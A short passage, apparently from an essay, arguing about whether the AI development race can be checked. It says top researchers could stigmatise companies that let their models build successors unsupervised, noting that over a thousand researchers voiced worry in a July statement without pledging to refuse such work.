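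He is probably right about most of these, but he also counts low barriers to entry, which don't apply to the most advanced models because few organisations can afford the chips to train one. His model also treats the rewards for racing as fixed, but a stigma is meant to change them. If the best researchers refused to work for a company that had let its models build a successor unsupervised, racing would deprive that company of people it badly needs. More than a thousand such researchers expressed worry in the July statement, but none of them promised to refuse such work.
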